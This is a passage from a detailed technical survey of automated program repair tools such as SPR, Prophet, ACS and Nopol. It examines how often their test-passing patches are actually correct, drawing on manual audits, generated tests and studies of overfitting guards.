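SPR arrived at `isostr != 0` in the same way as `q != 5`, by excluding the value it had seen in passing tests. The value 0 covers every call that belongs in the other branch, because the pointer is 0 whenever the caller passes no string, whereas the value 5 covers only orders of 5 items. SPR cannot distinguish these two cases from the recorded values. The thousands of passing tests help less than one might expect, because few of them ran the faulty code.

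The core definition also allows a condition that checks whether `isostr` equals the exact memory address from the failing run, which would match the records just as well. Long and Rinard don't discuss such candidates, but the address may change from one run to the next, in which case the validation run would reject the patch.

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) gives a narrower rule, under which SPR takes constants only from runs of the failing tests. SPR then could not generate `q != 5` in the discount example and would be left with `q == 8`. But the rule also seems to exclude `isostr != 0`, because the 0 came from passing tests, so the 2015 definition fits the published repair better.

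### Thirty-eight plausible patches, eleven correct

Long and Rinard tested SPR on the benchmark that Qi and colleagues had used to re-examine GenProg. They concluded that 36 of the benchmark's 105 supposed defects were deliberate changes to the programs' behavior, which left 69 defects in eight programs. They gave SPR a limit of 12 hours for each defect.

| Tool | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
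|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 16 of 69 | 1 |
| AE | 25 of 69 | 2 |
| SPR | 38 of 69 | 11 |

Long and Rinard judged correctness by hand and also compared each patch with the developers' fix. By their count, 29% of SPR's plausible patches (those that passed the tests) were correct, against 6% for GenProg and 8% for AE. This is a large improvement, but 27 of SPR's 38 plausible patches were still incorrect.

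Condition synthesis accounts for less of the improvement than the paper's title suggests. Only three of the 11 correct patches, including the `DatePeriod` repair, contain a synthesized condition that isn't always true or always false. Of the other eight, one deletes code, one sends every run down the same branch, one inserts an unconditional jump, and five change or insert statements without any condition.

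SPR's search space contained a correct patch for 19 of the 69 defects, but SPR didn't return it for eight of them. Long and Rinard classify seven of the 19 as needing a synthesized condition, and SPR returned the correct patch for three of those. It returned the correct patch for eight of the other 12. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that conditions offer more ways than other changes to pass the tests by accident.

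### Deleted branches and a length of 42

Long and Rinard's papers sort only the correct patches by type, so they don't include a count of how many of the 27 incorrect patches are special-case guards. Long and Rinard released the patches in an archive, *Staged Program Repair in SPR (Supplementary Material)*. The makers of a competing tool counted patches that delete functionality.

In *Angelix*, Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury examined SPR's patches for five of the eight programs and found that 13 of 31, or 42%, deleted functionality. These included four of the five patches for libtiff, a TIFF image library. Across all eight programs, the rate was 45%. Their own tool, Angelix, uses symbolic execution to find the required values, then looks for the smallest change to the existing expressions. Six of its 28 patches deleted functionality. They note that SPR came from the group that had criticized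 GenProg for deleting functionality.

These 13 patches are not a subset of the 27 incorrect ones. Mechtaev and colleagues counted all of SPR's patches for the five programs, including those equivalent to the developers' fixes, and at least one of SPR's correct patches is a deletion.

They print one of the libtiff patches in full. With the names shortened, it reads:

```
if (nstrips > 1 && compression == NONE && bytes[0] != bytes[1] && !(1))
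```

SPR tightened the condition and filled the blank with 1, meaning true. This made the whole condition always false, so the program never runs the code it guards, and every test in the suite passes. The developers had only changed `nstrips > 1` to `nstrips > 2`.

SPR could have achieved the same thing by adding `!(nstrips == 2)`, since a whole number that is greater than 1 and isn't 2 must be greater than 2. Long and Rinard list a correct change of condition for this defect in SPR's search space. In their technical report, the first plausible patch and the first correct one have the same position in the search. The two patches therefore seem to have come from the same schema at the same place, and to differ only in what fills the blank. SPR returned a constant, although a check for a single value would have been correct.

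Mechtaev and colleagues also quote a real special-case guard from SPR:

```
if (... || regex_len == 42)
```

Mechtaev and colleagues describe a patch with the same form as `q > 10 || q == 8`, though they don't name the defect. SPR loosened an existing condition for regular expressions (text search patterns) of length exactly 42, a number that presumably came from the failing test. They warn that such a patch may work only for that test. They write that SPR "often" generates patches of this kind but don't say how often.

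### Prophet: the same patches in a different order

In eight cases SPR's search space contained a correct patch that SPR didn't return, so testing candidates in a better order might have found some of them. Prophet, which Long and Rinard introduced in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, searches the same space but replaces SPR's fixed order with one learned from human patches.

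Prophet learns from successful patches in open-source projects. For each patch, it compares the structure of the code before and after the change and extracts two sets of features. One describes the kind of change and the code around it. The other describes how the patch uses a value compared with how the original code uses it. A feature might be that the patch checks a pointer that the next statement dereferences.

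The model is log-linear. Each feature f_i has a weight w_i, and the probability that a candidate patch is correct is proportional to exp(w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + …). Training sets the weights to maximize the probability of the human patches. Given a new bug, Prophet ranks the candidates by this probability and tests them in that order.

Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for 15 of the 69 defects, compared with 11 for SPR. The difference was one defect each in libtiff, PHP, the compression program gzip and the BASIC compiler fbc. Both tools used the same tests, so the improvement came from information about what human patches look like.

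Ranking the patches better doesn't help if the search space contains no correct one. In the discount example, Prophet might have ranked `q == 8` above `q != 5` or the reverse, but it would have returned a wrong patch either way. At least as Long and Rinard describe it, Prophet has no threshold below which it withholds a patch that passes the test suite.

### Counting the wrong patches

SPR and Prophet normally stop at the first plausible patch, so a normal run doesn't show how many others they could have returned. For the 2016 study, Long and Rinard let both tools continue for 12 hours and counted every plausible patch. They built 16 versions of the search space by varying the number of suspicious statements (100, 200, 300 or 2,000) and switching two extensions on or off. One extension allowed more complicated replacement values. The other added `<` and `>` to the synthesized conditions and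 let them compare two variables, which makes accidental conditions such as `p < q` possible.

Some version of the space contained a correct patch for 24 defects, five more than the standard one. Long and Rinard ran the tools on these 24 only. The results for the standard 200 statements were:

| Tool and conditions | Plausible patches outside PHP | Of these, correct | Plausible patches for PHP | Of these, correct | Defects with a correct patch first |
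|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, standard | 2,558 | 8 | 197 | 15 | 11 |
| SPR, with comparisons | 10,823 | 6 | 330 | 13 | 11 |
| Prophet, standard | 2,564 | 7 | 285 | 18 | 15 |
| Prophet, with comparisons | 10,968 | 6 | 447 | 13 | 11 |

Outside PHP, the standard version of SPR found about 320 plausible patches for every correct one. For PHP, it found about 13. If anything, these figures are too favourable, because they leave out the 45 defects for which every plausible patch in the search spaces was wrong.

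Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, about ten times as many as any other program in the benchmark. For three PHP defects, only the correct patches passed the suite. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing one program with several others that differ from it in more than their tests.

In 2015, Long and Rinard calculated that adding comparisons would bring correct patches for two more defects into the search space, but warned that a larger space might also contain more wrong patches. Their 2016 results support this warning. Outside PHP, comparisons quadrupled the number of plausible patches. They never increased the number of defects for which either tool returned a correct patch first, whichever other settings Long and Rinard chose. Prophet did so for four fewer defects, which eliminated its lead over SPR.

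The number of correct patches found in 12 hours also fell, even though adding comparisons doesn't remove any correct patches from the search space. This is partly because plausible patches take longer to test. A tool can discard a bad candidate as soon as one test fails, but it has to run the whole suite on a plausible one.

The largest space, with 2,000 statements and both extensions, contained a correct patch for all 24 defects. Prophet's first patch was correct for only six and plausible but incorrect for 11. It found no patch for the other seven in 12 hours.

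## ACS: returning the test's expected result behind a condition

ACS (Accurate Condition Synthesis) is a Java tool based on Nopol's source code. While SPR copies values from the tests into its conditions, ACS copies the failing test's expected result into the program and puts a new condition in front of it. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Precise Condition Synthesis for Program Repair* that this operation had a reputation for overfitting, because the expected result is right for the test's input but may be wrong for any other. They argue that the operation becomes safe if the condition is precise enough.

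### Copying the answer

ACS finds the last statement that the failing test executed and inserts one of these lines before it:

```
if (c) return v;     the test expects the value v
if (c) throw e;      the test expects the exception e
```

If neither leads to a plausible patch, ACS changes an existing condition `d` to `d || c` or `d && !c`, much as SPR does. In every case, `c` must be true in the failing run.

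The expected result can also be a formula. One Commons Math function multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products, but it failed on lists with a single element. The test for this bug, Math3, expects `a[0] * b[0]`. ACS traces which parts of the test code compute the expected result, leaves out the parts that only set up the input, and copies the rest:

```
if (len == 1) { return a[0] * b[0]; }
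```

This is correct for every pair of one-element lists, but only because the test doesn't give the product as a number. If it had, ACS would have copied that number, and the patch would have returned it for every such pair under the same guard.

The argument that ACS's approach is safe relies on boundary cases, which are inputs that a program's main logic doesn't cover. Programmers usually handle them by immediately returning a value or throwing an exception. For example, one of ACS's patches is `if (marker == null) return false`. If false is the right answer whenever the marker is missing, returning it is correct even though ACS took the value from a single test.

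ACS discards a copied result unless the condition has the form of a boundary check. Equality with a constant, as in `x == 0`, always qualifies. A comparison such as `x > 1` qualifies only if the patch throws an exception when the comparison is true, on the assumption that the input is outside the range the function accepts.

These rules concern only the form of the condition, so a special-case guard such as `q == 8` also satisfies them. The precision has to come from how ACS chooses the variable and the constant.

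### Choosing a variable, then a predicate

Each condition checks one variable with one predicate, such as `> 10` in `q > 10`. Xiong and colleagues say that Prophet's learned ranking compares conditions only by their variables, so it can't rank one constant above another.

To choose variables for a condition, ACS first drops any variable that had the same value in two runs where the condition must give different results. It then sorts the rest by dependency. If the program calculates `x` from `y`, or assigns `x` inside an `if` or loop that checks `y`, then `x` depends on `y`. ACS tries `x` first because `y` was probably only an intermediate step in computing `x`. It uses only the first two levels of this ordering. A test's inputs usually enter a function as parameters, which are at the bottom of the ordering, so ACS tends to postpone conditions that merely recognize a test input.

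ACS also treats an expression from another condition in the function as a variable. This helped it repair the root-finding function for which Nopol had produced the guard `-1 == b`. ACS treated `fa*fb` as a variable and changed the condition to `fa*fb >= 0 && !(fa*fb == 0)`, which is equivalent to the developers' `fa * fb > 0.0`.

**Documentation.** Java programmers can describe a function's exceptions in comments, for example that it throws an exception if `initial` is not between `min` and `max`. When ACS builds a guard for that exception, it considers only the variable `initial`, because it is the subject of the sentence. This rules out conditions that happen to fit the test's value of `max`. The matching is crude enough that ACS would have picked the wrong variable in one function, where "value" in a comment meant the value of `fieldType` but the function also had a variable called `value`.

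To find predicates for a variable, ACS searches GitHub for `if` conditions on variables of the same type with similar names, where sharing one word is enough. If the variable's name has only one or two letters, ACS requires the name of the surrounding function to be similar instead. It keeps the 20 most common predicates from these conditions. It also has a short fixed list of cases that programmers often forget, such as the largest and smallest integers.

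The constants in ACS's conditions come from other people's programs or the fixed list. If a test uses an order of 73 items, SPR can generate `q == 73` directly, but ACS can do so only if that check appears in a similar context in someone else's program.

ACS also never generates `x != v` as a new condition, so it could not have produced `q != 5`. Xiong and colleagues excluded this form because they think developers are unlikely to overlook so large a set of inputs.

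### The least common multiple

Math99, another bug in Commons Math, shows the steps working together. The function returns the least common multiple of two integers, and ACS added the lines marked with a plus sign:

```
  int lcm = Math.abs(mulAndCheck(a / gcd(a, b), b));
+ if (lcm == Integer.MIN_VALUE) {
+     throw new ArithmeticException();
+ }
  return lcm;
```

A Java `int` ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest value, `Integer.MIN_VALUE`, has no positive counterpart, so `Math.abs` returns it unchanged and the function returns a negative result. The failing test calls the function with `a` set to `Integer.MIN_VALUE` and `b` set to 1, and expects an `ArithmeticException`. A passing test uses 1 and 50 and expects 50.

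Any condition that is true in the first test and false in the second produces a plausible patch:

| Condition for the exception | Result on other inputs |
|---|---|
| `lcm == Integer.MIN_VALUE` | correct |
| `a == Integer.MIN_VALUE` | misses the same failure when `a` and `b` change places |
| `b == 1` | throws for 6 and 1, where the answer is 6 |
| `lcm < 10` | throws for 2 and 3, where the answer is 6 |
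| `lcm != 50` | throws unless the answer is exactly 50 |

ACS tries `lcm` before `a` or `b` because `lcm` depends on both. This order matters most for avoiding `b == 1`, a special-case guard that a ranking by popularity might well have kept because 1 is such a common number. For `lcm`, the check against `Integer.MIN_VALUE` is on the fixed list, `!= 50` is not allowed, and `< 10` would have to be common in similar code. ACS chose the check against `Integer.MIN_VALUE`, which the library's developers had also added. The copied exception is correct whenever `lcm` has this value, regardless of `a` and `b`.

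In *Program that repairs programs*, an article for Microsoft Research, Sun gives `b == 1` as an example of a condition earlier tools might generate. The article's other example throws the exception on every call, but that would fail the test with 1 and 50.

### Twenty-three patches for 224 bugs

Xiong and colleagues ran ACS on 224 bugs from four of the five Java projects in Defects4J, leaving out the fifth because their fault localization software didn't support it. ACS produced 23 patches, and they judged 18 of them correct. The preprint and Sun's account of the version published in 2017 agree on these totals.

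| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | 18 | 5 | 78.3% |
| jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg | 5 | 22 | 18.5% |
| Nopol | 5 | 30 | 14.3% |

Precision here is the share of patched bugs whose first plausible patch is correct. The figures for the two older tools come from the manual audit by Martinez and colleagues. Together, the earlier tools in the comparison correctly patched only two of the 18 bugs.

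ACS's GitHub searches could have found the correct fixes, since GitHub also hosts the repaired versions of these libraries. Xiong and colleagues therefore excluded files from the project being repaired and its known copies. For the bugs that ACS repaired correctly, they also checked the search results by hand and deleted any possible clones.

Sixteen of ACS's 18 correct patches copy the test's expected result. Ten throw the expected exception and six return the expected value. The other two change an existing condition.

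However, most of ACS's precision comes from returning no patch for many bugs. Xiong and colleagues examined the developers' fixes and found only 19 that ACS could have generated. ACS repaired 18 of these bugs and returned no patch for the other, Time19, because the correct variable was on the third level of the dependency ordering. All five incorrect patches were therefore for bugs whose fixes, at least as the developers wrote them, were outside ACS's search space, so better ranking would not have made those patches correct. There were 205 such bugs, and ACS returned no patch for 200 of them. Some of these may have had no plausible patch within its reach anyway, but limits such as the 20 predicates and the two levels also make ACS reject patches that would pass the tests.

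These limits prevent ACS from making some repairs. *Learning to Synthesize* (2018) describes L2S, a successor to ACS, and compares it with ACS and Nopol. ACS made the most correct repairs and the fewest incorrect ones. L2S correctly repaired two fewer bugs than ACS and produced more wrong patches, but it made four repairs that neither of the other tools could. All four were outside ACS's search space, which has no new method calls or arithmetic.

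An independent check later removed one patch from the list of correct ones. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, collected 638 patches from 14 repair tools and generated about 4.5 million tests from the developers' repaired programs. If a patch failed any of these tests, it behaved differently from the developers' version. The tests raised alarms about three of the 18 ACS patches:

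- For Lang35, the patched program throws exceptions on inputs that the developers' version accepts. Well over a hundred generated tests failed, and the original authors agreed that the patch was wrong.
- For Lang7, the program throws the right exception from a different function. Ye and colleagues dismissed this alarm.
- For Math93, which concerns the logarithm of a factorial, the result for 10 differs in the last of 17 digits because the developers look up small cases in a table. They dismissed this one too.

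This leaves 17 correct patches out of 23, or 73.9%, which is still far above the older tools. With so few patches, though, a single misjudged patch changes the figure by more than four points. The generated tests caught only 72% of the patches in the collection that researchers already considered wrong, so a patch the tests don't flag may still be wrong.

Lang35 is the best-documented failure of the method, because Xiong and colleagues don't print any of the five patches they themselves judged incorrect. ACS had only one candidate variable for this bug, so there was nothing for the dependency ordering to rank. The exceptions on valid inputs suggest that the guard was too broad, which can easily happen when a condition tests one variable but the error depends on two.

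### What each step contributed

Xiong and colleagues do not report the precision with each step switched off in turn, but their data give some idea of how much each step contributes. They first tested the steps on existing conditions in nine projects, measuring how highly each step would have ranked what the programmers had written.

The dependency ordering put 89.9% of 20,604 variables on its first level, but this figure overstates how much the ordering helps. The correct variable was on average 40.3% of the way down the full list, compared with an expected 50% for random ordering, so the first level must often contain most of the variables.

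The variable ordering also had mixed results on the 18 repaired bugs. Seven had only one candidate variable. For Math25 and Math85, there were 12 candidates, and the ordering put the correct one second and first, respectively. But for Chart14, Chart19 and Math3, it put the correct variable last, and ACS avoided a wrong patch only because none of the common predicates fitted the variables ahead of it.

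The documentation step helped least. No comment described the exception for 97.8% of the conditions guarding one, and most of the existing comments mentioned no variable. The step removed only one variable across the repaired bugs. Still, when Xiong and colleagues reran ACS without it, they got one more incorrect patch.

Predicate ranking seems to have helped the most. For each of the 18 bugs, Xiong and colleagues counted the variables that could have led to a wrong patch if ACS had compared them with their values in the failing test, as SPR does. Predicate ranking blocked 35 of these variables. The total overstates how often ranking mattered, because 19 of the 35 belong to one bug, Math82, and nine bugs had none to block. Twelve of the 18 patches use a predicate found on GitHub, but four of those predicates are just `== null`, which could have been on the fixed list.

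### When other people's code is a good guide

A copied result is correct if it is the right answer for every input that satisfies the condition. This is easier with exceptions, because a function can reject a wide range of invalid inputs in the same way. A returned value is usually right for many inputs only if they all have the same answer, as with a missing marker.

Other people's code helps ACS find such conditions when they depend on facts that many programs share. For example, programmers often write `< 21` in factorial functions because 20! is the largest factorial that fits into a 64-bit integer. In Math35, two failing tests concerned `elitismRate`, which should be between 0 and 1. ACS produced a guard for each, `elitismRate < 0` and `elitismRate > 1`. A test can supply an example of an invalid rate, but ACS got the limit of 1 from the way programmers usually check rates.

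The same evidence can mislead when similar names refer to different things. ACS would treat conditions on `exchangeRate` as evidence about `elitismRate` because the names share a word, even though an exchange rate can be greater than 1 and an elitism rate can't. The search can also miss the right predicate, as it did for a third of the 14,270 predicates that Xiong and colleagues tested. Commons Math was the source of 12 of the 18 patches originally judged correct and four of the five incorrect ones. In that project, the ranking placed at least one wrong predicate ahead of the right one, or offered only wrong ones, in about 41% of cases.

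Popularity is least useful for rules specific to one program. Suppose the shop's discount code were a function that returned a percentage, 0 or 10, and the failing test expected 10 for an order of 8 items. The line `if (q >= 8) return 10` would be correct, but ACS would discard it because it accepts comparisons such as `>=` only when the guarded statement throws an exception. ACS does allow the special-case guard `if (q == 8) return 10`, and would return it if `== 8` were among the 20 most common predicates in similarly named functions. Customers ordering 9 or 10 items would then still get no discount.

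If `== 8` were less common, ACS would then loosen `q > 10`. It could reach the shop's rule by adding `q > 7`, but `q > 5` and `q > 6` would pass the same tests. ACS would choose the number other programmers used most often, though their code contains no information about this shop's discount.

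## What a manual audit of 84 patches found

The figures for Nopol and jGenProg in the ACS comparison come from an audit in which the two tools' developers judged Defects4J patches. Durieux, Martinez and colleagues published the first results in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), after judging 42 of 59 patches. For the later journal article, Martinez and colleagues ran the tools again and judged all 84 patches.

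The experiment covered 224 bugs: 106 in Commons Math, 65 in Commons Lang, 27 in the date library Joda-Time and 26 in JFreeChart, which draws charts. (Two were unusable, one because its test depended on the machine and the other because it duplicated another bug.)

The authors ran Nopol, jGenProg, and jKali, the Java version of the deletion tool Kali. They gave each tool three hours per bug and stopped it at its first plausible patch. Together, the tools patched 47 of the bugs. Nopol patched 35 of them, including 18 that neither of the other tools patched.

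### Eleven correct patches

For each patch, one author studied the code and then defended a verdict to a second author in a live session. (The 2015 report mentions only one judge per patch.) They judged each patch by whether it was equivalent to the library developers' fix. Once the two agreed, they wrote and published a short explanation. If they disagreed or had doubts, they labelled the patch "unknown". The work took more than ten full days, or roughly an hour per patch.

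| Tool | Patches | Correct | Incorrect | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 84 | 11 | 61 | 12 |

All three tools correctly patched Math50, so the 11 correct patches repair only nine bugs, or 4% of the 224. The ACS comparison counts the unknown patches as incorrect in its precision figures, so it lists 30 incorrect patches for Nopol instead of 25.

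Martinez and colleagues attribute the 12 unknown verdicts to their lack of domain knowledge, but their difficulty ratings don't quite fit this. They rated eight patches "expert", meaning they could not validate them. All eight came from Nopol, and none was easy to read. They labelled four of these patches unknown but the other four incorrect. They also labelled two patches for Math85 unknown while rating them easy to judge. Perhaps the two judges disagreed about those.

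The 2015 sample and the journal article share 37 combinations of tool and bug, and only one verdict changed between them. jGenProg's patch for Math78 went from correct to unknown. This agreement is weak evidence that the verdicts are reliable, since the authors may have carried over their earlier ones. The two Math78 patches may also have been different, because jGenProg makes random choices.

### Second opinions

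The authors had a conflict of interest because they had written all three tools. They still rejected most of the patches, but later checks suggest they accepted too many.

Yu and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the audit, rechecked the five Nopol patches that the audit had judged correct. Automatically generated tests had failed for three of them, the patches for Chart5, Lang58 and Math50. Two of the researchers then reread those three patches and concluded that none was correct. That leaves two correct patches out of 35 for Nopol and eight out of 84 for the whole audit. Yu and colleagues also ran another version of Nopol on the same 224 bugs. It patched 42 of them, and they again judged only two patches correct.

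In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) ran a larger check with outside annotators. They collected 189 patches that three groups of tool authors had already labelled, with the audit as one source. They recruited 35 professional programmers and gave each patch to five of them. The programmers saw the library developers' fix, the generated patch, the source code and the failing test, and had to decide whether the two patches were equivalent.

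All five annotators gave the same answer for 118 patches, and the tool authors' labels matched 105 of these (89.0%). A majority of annotators agreed on 187 patches, and the tool authors' labels matched 166 of these (88.8%). Cohen's kappa for the majority answers was about 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

These rates look reassuring mainly because most of the patches were wrong and both sides recognized them as wrong. The picture changes when the majority answers are split by the authors' original label:

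| Tool authors' label | Patches with a majority answer | Annotators said correct | Annotators said incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43 | 33 | 10 |
| Incorrect | 135 | 2 | 133 |
| Unknown | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The annotators overturned 23% of the "correct" labels but only about 1% of the "incorrect" ones, so an author's rejection of a patch was much more reliable than an acceptance. The nine unknown patches probably came from the audit, because five are Nopol's, the same number as in the audit's table. If so, it seems reasonable to count unknown patches as incorrect, as the ACS comparison did.

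One of the overturned labels is for jGenProg's Math73 patch, which the audit had accepted as correct. An automatically generated test also gave a different result on the patched program. If this patch is wrong too, the audit's total falls to seven correct patches for six bugs.

The annotators are not an ideal standard either. Each labelled 27 patches in at most an hour, or about two minutes per patch, whereas the audit had taken about an hour per patch. They had an average of 3.5 years of work experience. Some correct patches look odd, such as the stopwatch guard `stopTime < STATE_RUNNING`, and take time to recognize as correct, so some of the ten reversals may be the annotators' mistakes. Le and colleagues later wrote to 11 annotators who had disagreed with a majority. Eight replied, and five changed their answers after a second look. The rates also include patches from other groups, so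 they don't give an error rate for the audit's 84.

Careful judges can differ about whether a patch is equivalent to the developers' fix. In their own evaluation, Nopol's creators accepted a patch for the bug Lang46 that used the guard `escapeSingleQuote` where the library developers had used `escapeForwardSlash`. The audit, by many of the same people, lists Nopol's patch for Lang46 as incorrect, though the patch may have changed between the two studies.

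Le and colleagues print the guard next to the developers' fix, which helps explain the difficulty. The developers added a new option, `escapeForwardSlash`, to the function, so Nopol could not use it. In the call that handles Java strings, the developers set both options to false. If every other call also gives them equal values, the two patches behave identically in the current program, but a future caller could set the options differently. The verdict then depends on whether the judge compares the functions or the programs.

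### Three patches up close

Martinez and colleagues print only one Nopol patch, the stopwatch guard. Yu and colleagues describe what their version of Nopol did with the same bug and two others from the audit.

**Lang44: a number parser.** The function turns text into a number, and an `L` at the end marks a long integer, as in `25L`. It stores the text without its last character in `numeric`. The relevant code, slightly shortened, is:

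```
if (dec == null && exp == null
    && (numeric.charAt(0) == '-' && isDigits(numeric.substring(1))
        || isDigits(numeric))) {
    return createLong(numeric);
}
throw new NumberFormatException(...);
```

If the input is just `L`, `numeric` is empty and the function crashes when it tries to read the first character. It should throw a `NumberFormatException` instead. The developers added a check at the top of the function that rejects any single character that isn't a digit.

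Nopol shortened the condition to `dec == null && exp == null`. The empty text now reaches `createLong`, which throws the right kind of exception. Yu and colleagues accept the patch because they expect `createLong` to reject every other malformed number.

One of the two Nopol patches that survived the second review may cause a small regression because it deletes part of a condition. The deleted check rejects a leading plus sign, which Java's standard parser for long integers has accepted since version 7. If `createLong` uses that parser, the patched function turns `+5L` into 5, while the developers' version throws an exception.

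When Yu and colleagues supplied generated tests, Nopol sometimes put the guard `1 < val.length()` before the `if` instead, where `val` is the full text. This guard is correct because a lone `L` is the only input that reaches this code with nothing in front of the `L`. It looks like a special-case guard because it excludes only text as long as the failing input.

For Lang55, a stopwatch bug, Yu and colleagues' version of Nopol produced the guard `runningState != STATE_SUSPENDED` instead of `stopTime < STATE_RUNNING`. The new guard is equivalent to the developers' check that the stopwatch is running, because an earlier check in the function already rejects every state except running and suspended.

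With the generated tests, Nopol produced another guard:

```
if (stopTime <= startTime) stopTime = System.currentTimeMillis();
```

Yu and colleagues also accept this patch, because `stopTime` is −1 while the watch runs and is normally later than `startTime` once the watch is suspended.

But the clock counts in milliseconds. If a program starts and suspends the watch within the same millisecond, and `startTime` comes from the same clock, the two values are equal. The guard is then true, and stopping the watch overwrites the saved time, just as in the original bug. Comparing the two times works on nearly every input, but only by accident. The tests did not expose the exception, and neither of the two judges noticed it.

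**Math85: two points around a root.** This is the bug in which the developers changed `fa * fb >= 0.0` to `fa * fb > 0.0`. A positive product means that the function has the same sign at both points, so they may not enclose a root. Nopol added a guard in front of the faulty check:

```
if (fa * fb < 0.0)
    if (fa * fb >= 0.0) ...
```

A number can't be both below zero and at least zero, so the code behind the second check never runs. The patch handles a product of zero correctly but disables the previously working check for positive products. The combined condition is constant, even though each half looks like a sensible comparison.

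### Why GenProg deletes and Nopol discriminates

Martinez and colleagues give two main reasons for the incorrect patches. Some remove faulty behaviour that the tests don't otherwise check, and others fit the test data too closely. They note that all three tools can remove code. jKali can delete it, jGenProg can replace a statement with a harmless one, and Nopol can add a guard.

Deletion was also the main kind of patch in the earlier audit by Qi and colleagues. GenProg, RSRepair and AE could rarely produce special-case guards because they only delete statements or copy in others from the same program, and do not synthesize conditions.

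Copying code can produce a correct patch if the right code already exists. In Math70, a method made the call `solve(min, max)`, which left out the mathematical function to solve. jGenProg copied the call `solve(f, min, max)` from elsewhere in the class, which matches the developers' fix. Nopol and jKali could not have made this repair.

When the program contains no such code, the easiest way to pass a failing test is often to stop the failing statement from running. This works even if passing tests run the same statement, as long as they don't check its effects.

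Nopol has less freedom to delete statements, because its preconditions must be true in every recorded passing test, even if the test doesn't check what the statement does. If the records include a passing test, Nopol needs a condition that separates the passing runs from the failing ones. When the real rule can't be inferred from the recorded values, the result may be a special-case guard or an accidental condition. SPR, which also tries plain true and false, can fail in either way.

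Martinez and colleagues used jKali to find weak tests, reasoning that a test suite must be missing something if it still passes after a tool removes code. Of jKali's 22 patches, only the one for Math50 was correct. The 2015 report had recommended excluding eight bugs from repair experiments because a patch that deleted code passed their tests. The journal article expands the list to 21 bugs and instead describes them as the most challenging in Defects4J, because a tool can repair them correctly only by using information that isn't in the tests.

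### How common special-case guards are

Martinez and colleagues sorted the patches by correctness, readability and difficulty, but not by the form of the condition, so the audit doesn't show how many of the 61 incorrect patches are special-case guards. They present their only example of fitting the test data, the 2×2 matrix, as something that may happen, and they don't link it to a specific bug. The one Nopol patch they print is correct, so special-case guards can't be counted from the article's listings either.

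Yu and colleagues sorted their patches by behaviour and judged 40 incorrect. Generated tests exposed 26 of these, of which seven had only an incomplete fix, 13 had only regressions and six had both. They identified the other 14 by reading the patches.

These numbers can't be used to count patches by form. In the discount example, both wrong patches are special-case guards, but `q == 8` leaves the fix incomplete and `q != 5` causes a regression. The contradictory guard in Math85 also causes a regression, although it contains no value from a test. The generated tests missed that patch.

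The jKali results provide some indirect evidence. jKali also patched 14 of the 35 bugs that Nopol patched, so a constant condition might have been enough to pass the tests for those bugs. It found no patch for the other 21, which suggests that Nopol's condition had to distinguish between test runs. Sixteen of Nopol's 25 incorrect patches are for these 21 bugs.

Four of those 16 are in Commons Lang, where jKali found no patches, possibly because the project is too complex for it. That leaves at least 12 incorrect patches that probably did more than disable code. Their conditions could be accidental, or nearly correct with one part missing, so 12 isn't an estimate of the number of special-case guards. The other nine incorrect patches could also include such guards.

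The published information on form is patchy for the other tools as well:

| Tool | Extent of wrong patches | What is known about their form |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 16 of 18 patched defects | 104 of 110 plausible patches equivalent to deletion |
| SPR | 27 of 38 patched defects | 13 of 31 patches in five programs delete functionality; one special-case guard in print |
| Nopol, own evaluation | 4 of 17 patches | all four in print |
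| Nopol, audit | 25 of 35 patches, 5 more unknown | no breakdown |
| Nopol, Yu and colleagues | 40 of 42 patches | breakdown by behaviour only |
| ACS | 6 of 23 patches, after one correction | no breakdown |

Only Nopol's own evaluation lists every wrong patch, so it is the only one in which we can count special-case guards. One of the four wrong patches, `-1 == b`, looks like a special-case guard, but it probably had the same effect as a deletion. At most one of the four is therefore a special-case guard, and perhaps none is. Four patches are far too few to generalize from.

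Nopol is also a poor tool for estimating how often repair tools in general special-case failing inputs, because it can seldom use a test's value as a constant. SPR should produce many more guards of this kind, but the only published indication of how many is Mechtaev and colleagues' word "often".

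## What happens when more tests are added

A test with 9 items would expose the discount patch with `q == 8`, and one with 3 would expose the patch with `q != 5`, but whoever writes those tests has to know what the shop should do with those orders. Xuan and colleagues knew the correct outputs when they added tests by hand for CM1 and other bugs. A test generator can produce thousands of inputs, but not the correct outputs to check them against.

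Yu and colleagues tried generated tests with Nopol on the 224 Defects4J bugs from the manual audit. With only the developers' tests, their version of Nopol had patched 42 of them, two correctly.

### Tests that demand the bug

The tests came from EvoSuite, a Java tool that starts with random tests and evolves them to run as much of the code as possible. EvoSuite then records what the program does on each input and uses that as the expected result. This is useful for warning developers when a later change alters the program's behaviour, but in a repair the expected results come from the buggy program.

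For the original discount code, `q > 10`, EvoSuite might generate these tests:

| Items ordered | Expected result in the generated test | Shop's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no discount | no discount |
| 8 | no discount | discount |
| 9 | no discount | discount |
| 15 | discount | discount |

The tests at 8 and 9 have the wrong expected output. Yu and colleagues call such tests "bug-exposing", although they pass on the buggy program and fail on a correct one.

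Nopol can't use all the generated tests. The developers' test requires a discount at 8 and the generated test requires none, so no condition satisfies both, and Nopol would find no patch.

### Dropping tests that contradict the others

Yu and colleagues' method, UnsatGuided, uses such contradictions to find the bad tests. ("Unsat" is short for unsatisfiable, a solver's verdict on requirements that nothing can meet.) It works as follows:

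1. Run Nopol with the developers' tests. If it finds no patch, stop. Otherwise, keep the patch and note how long the run took.
2. Generate tests for the files that the patch changes.
3. Add one generated test to the suite and run Nopol again, allowing twice the time of the first run.
4. If Nopol finds a patch, keep the test and the new patch. If it doesn't, drop the test and keep the previous patch.
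5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each remaining test, then return the latest patch.

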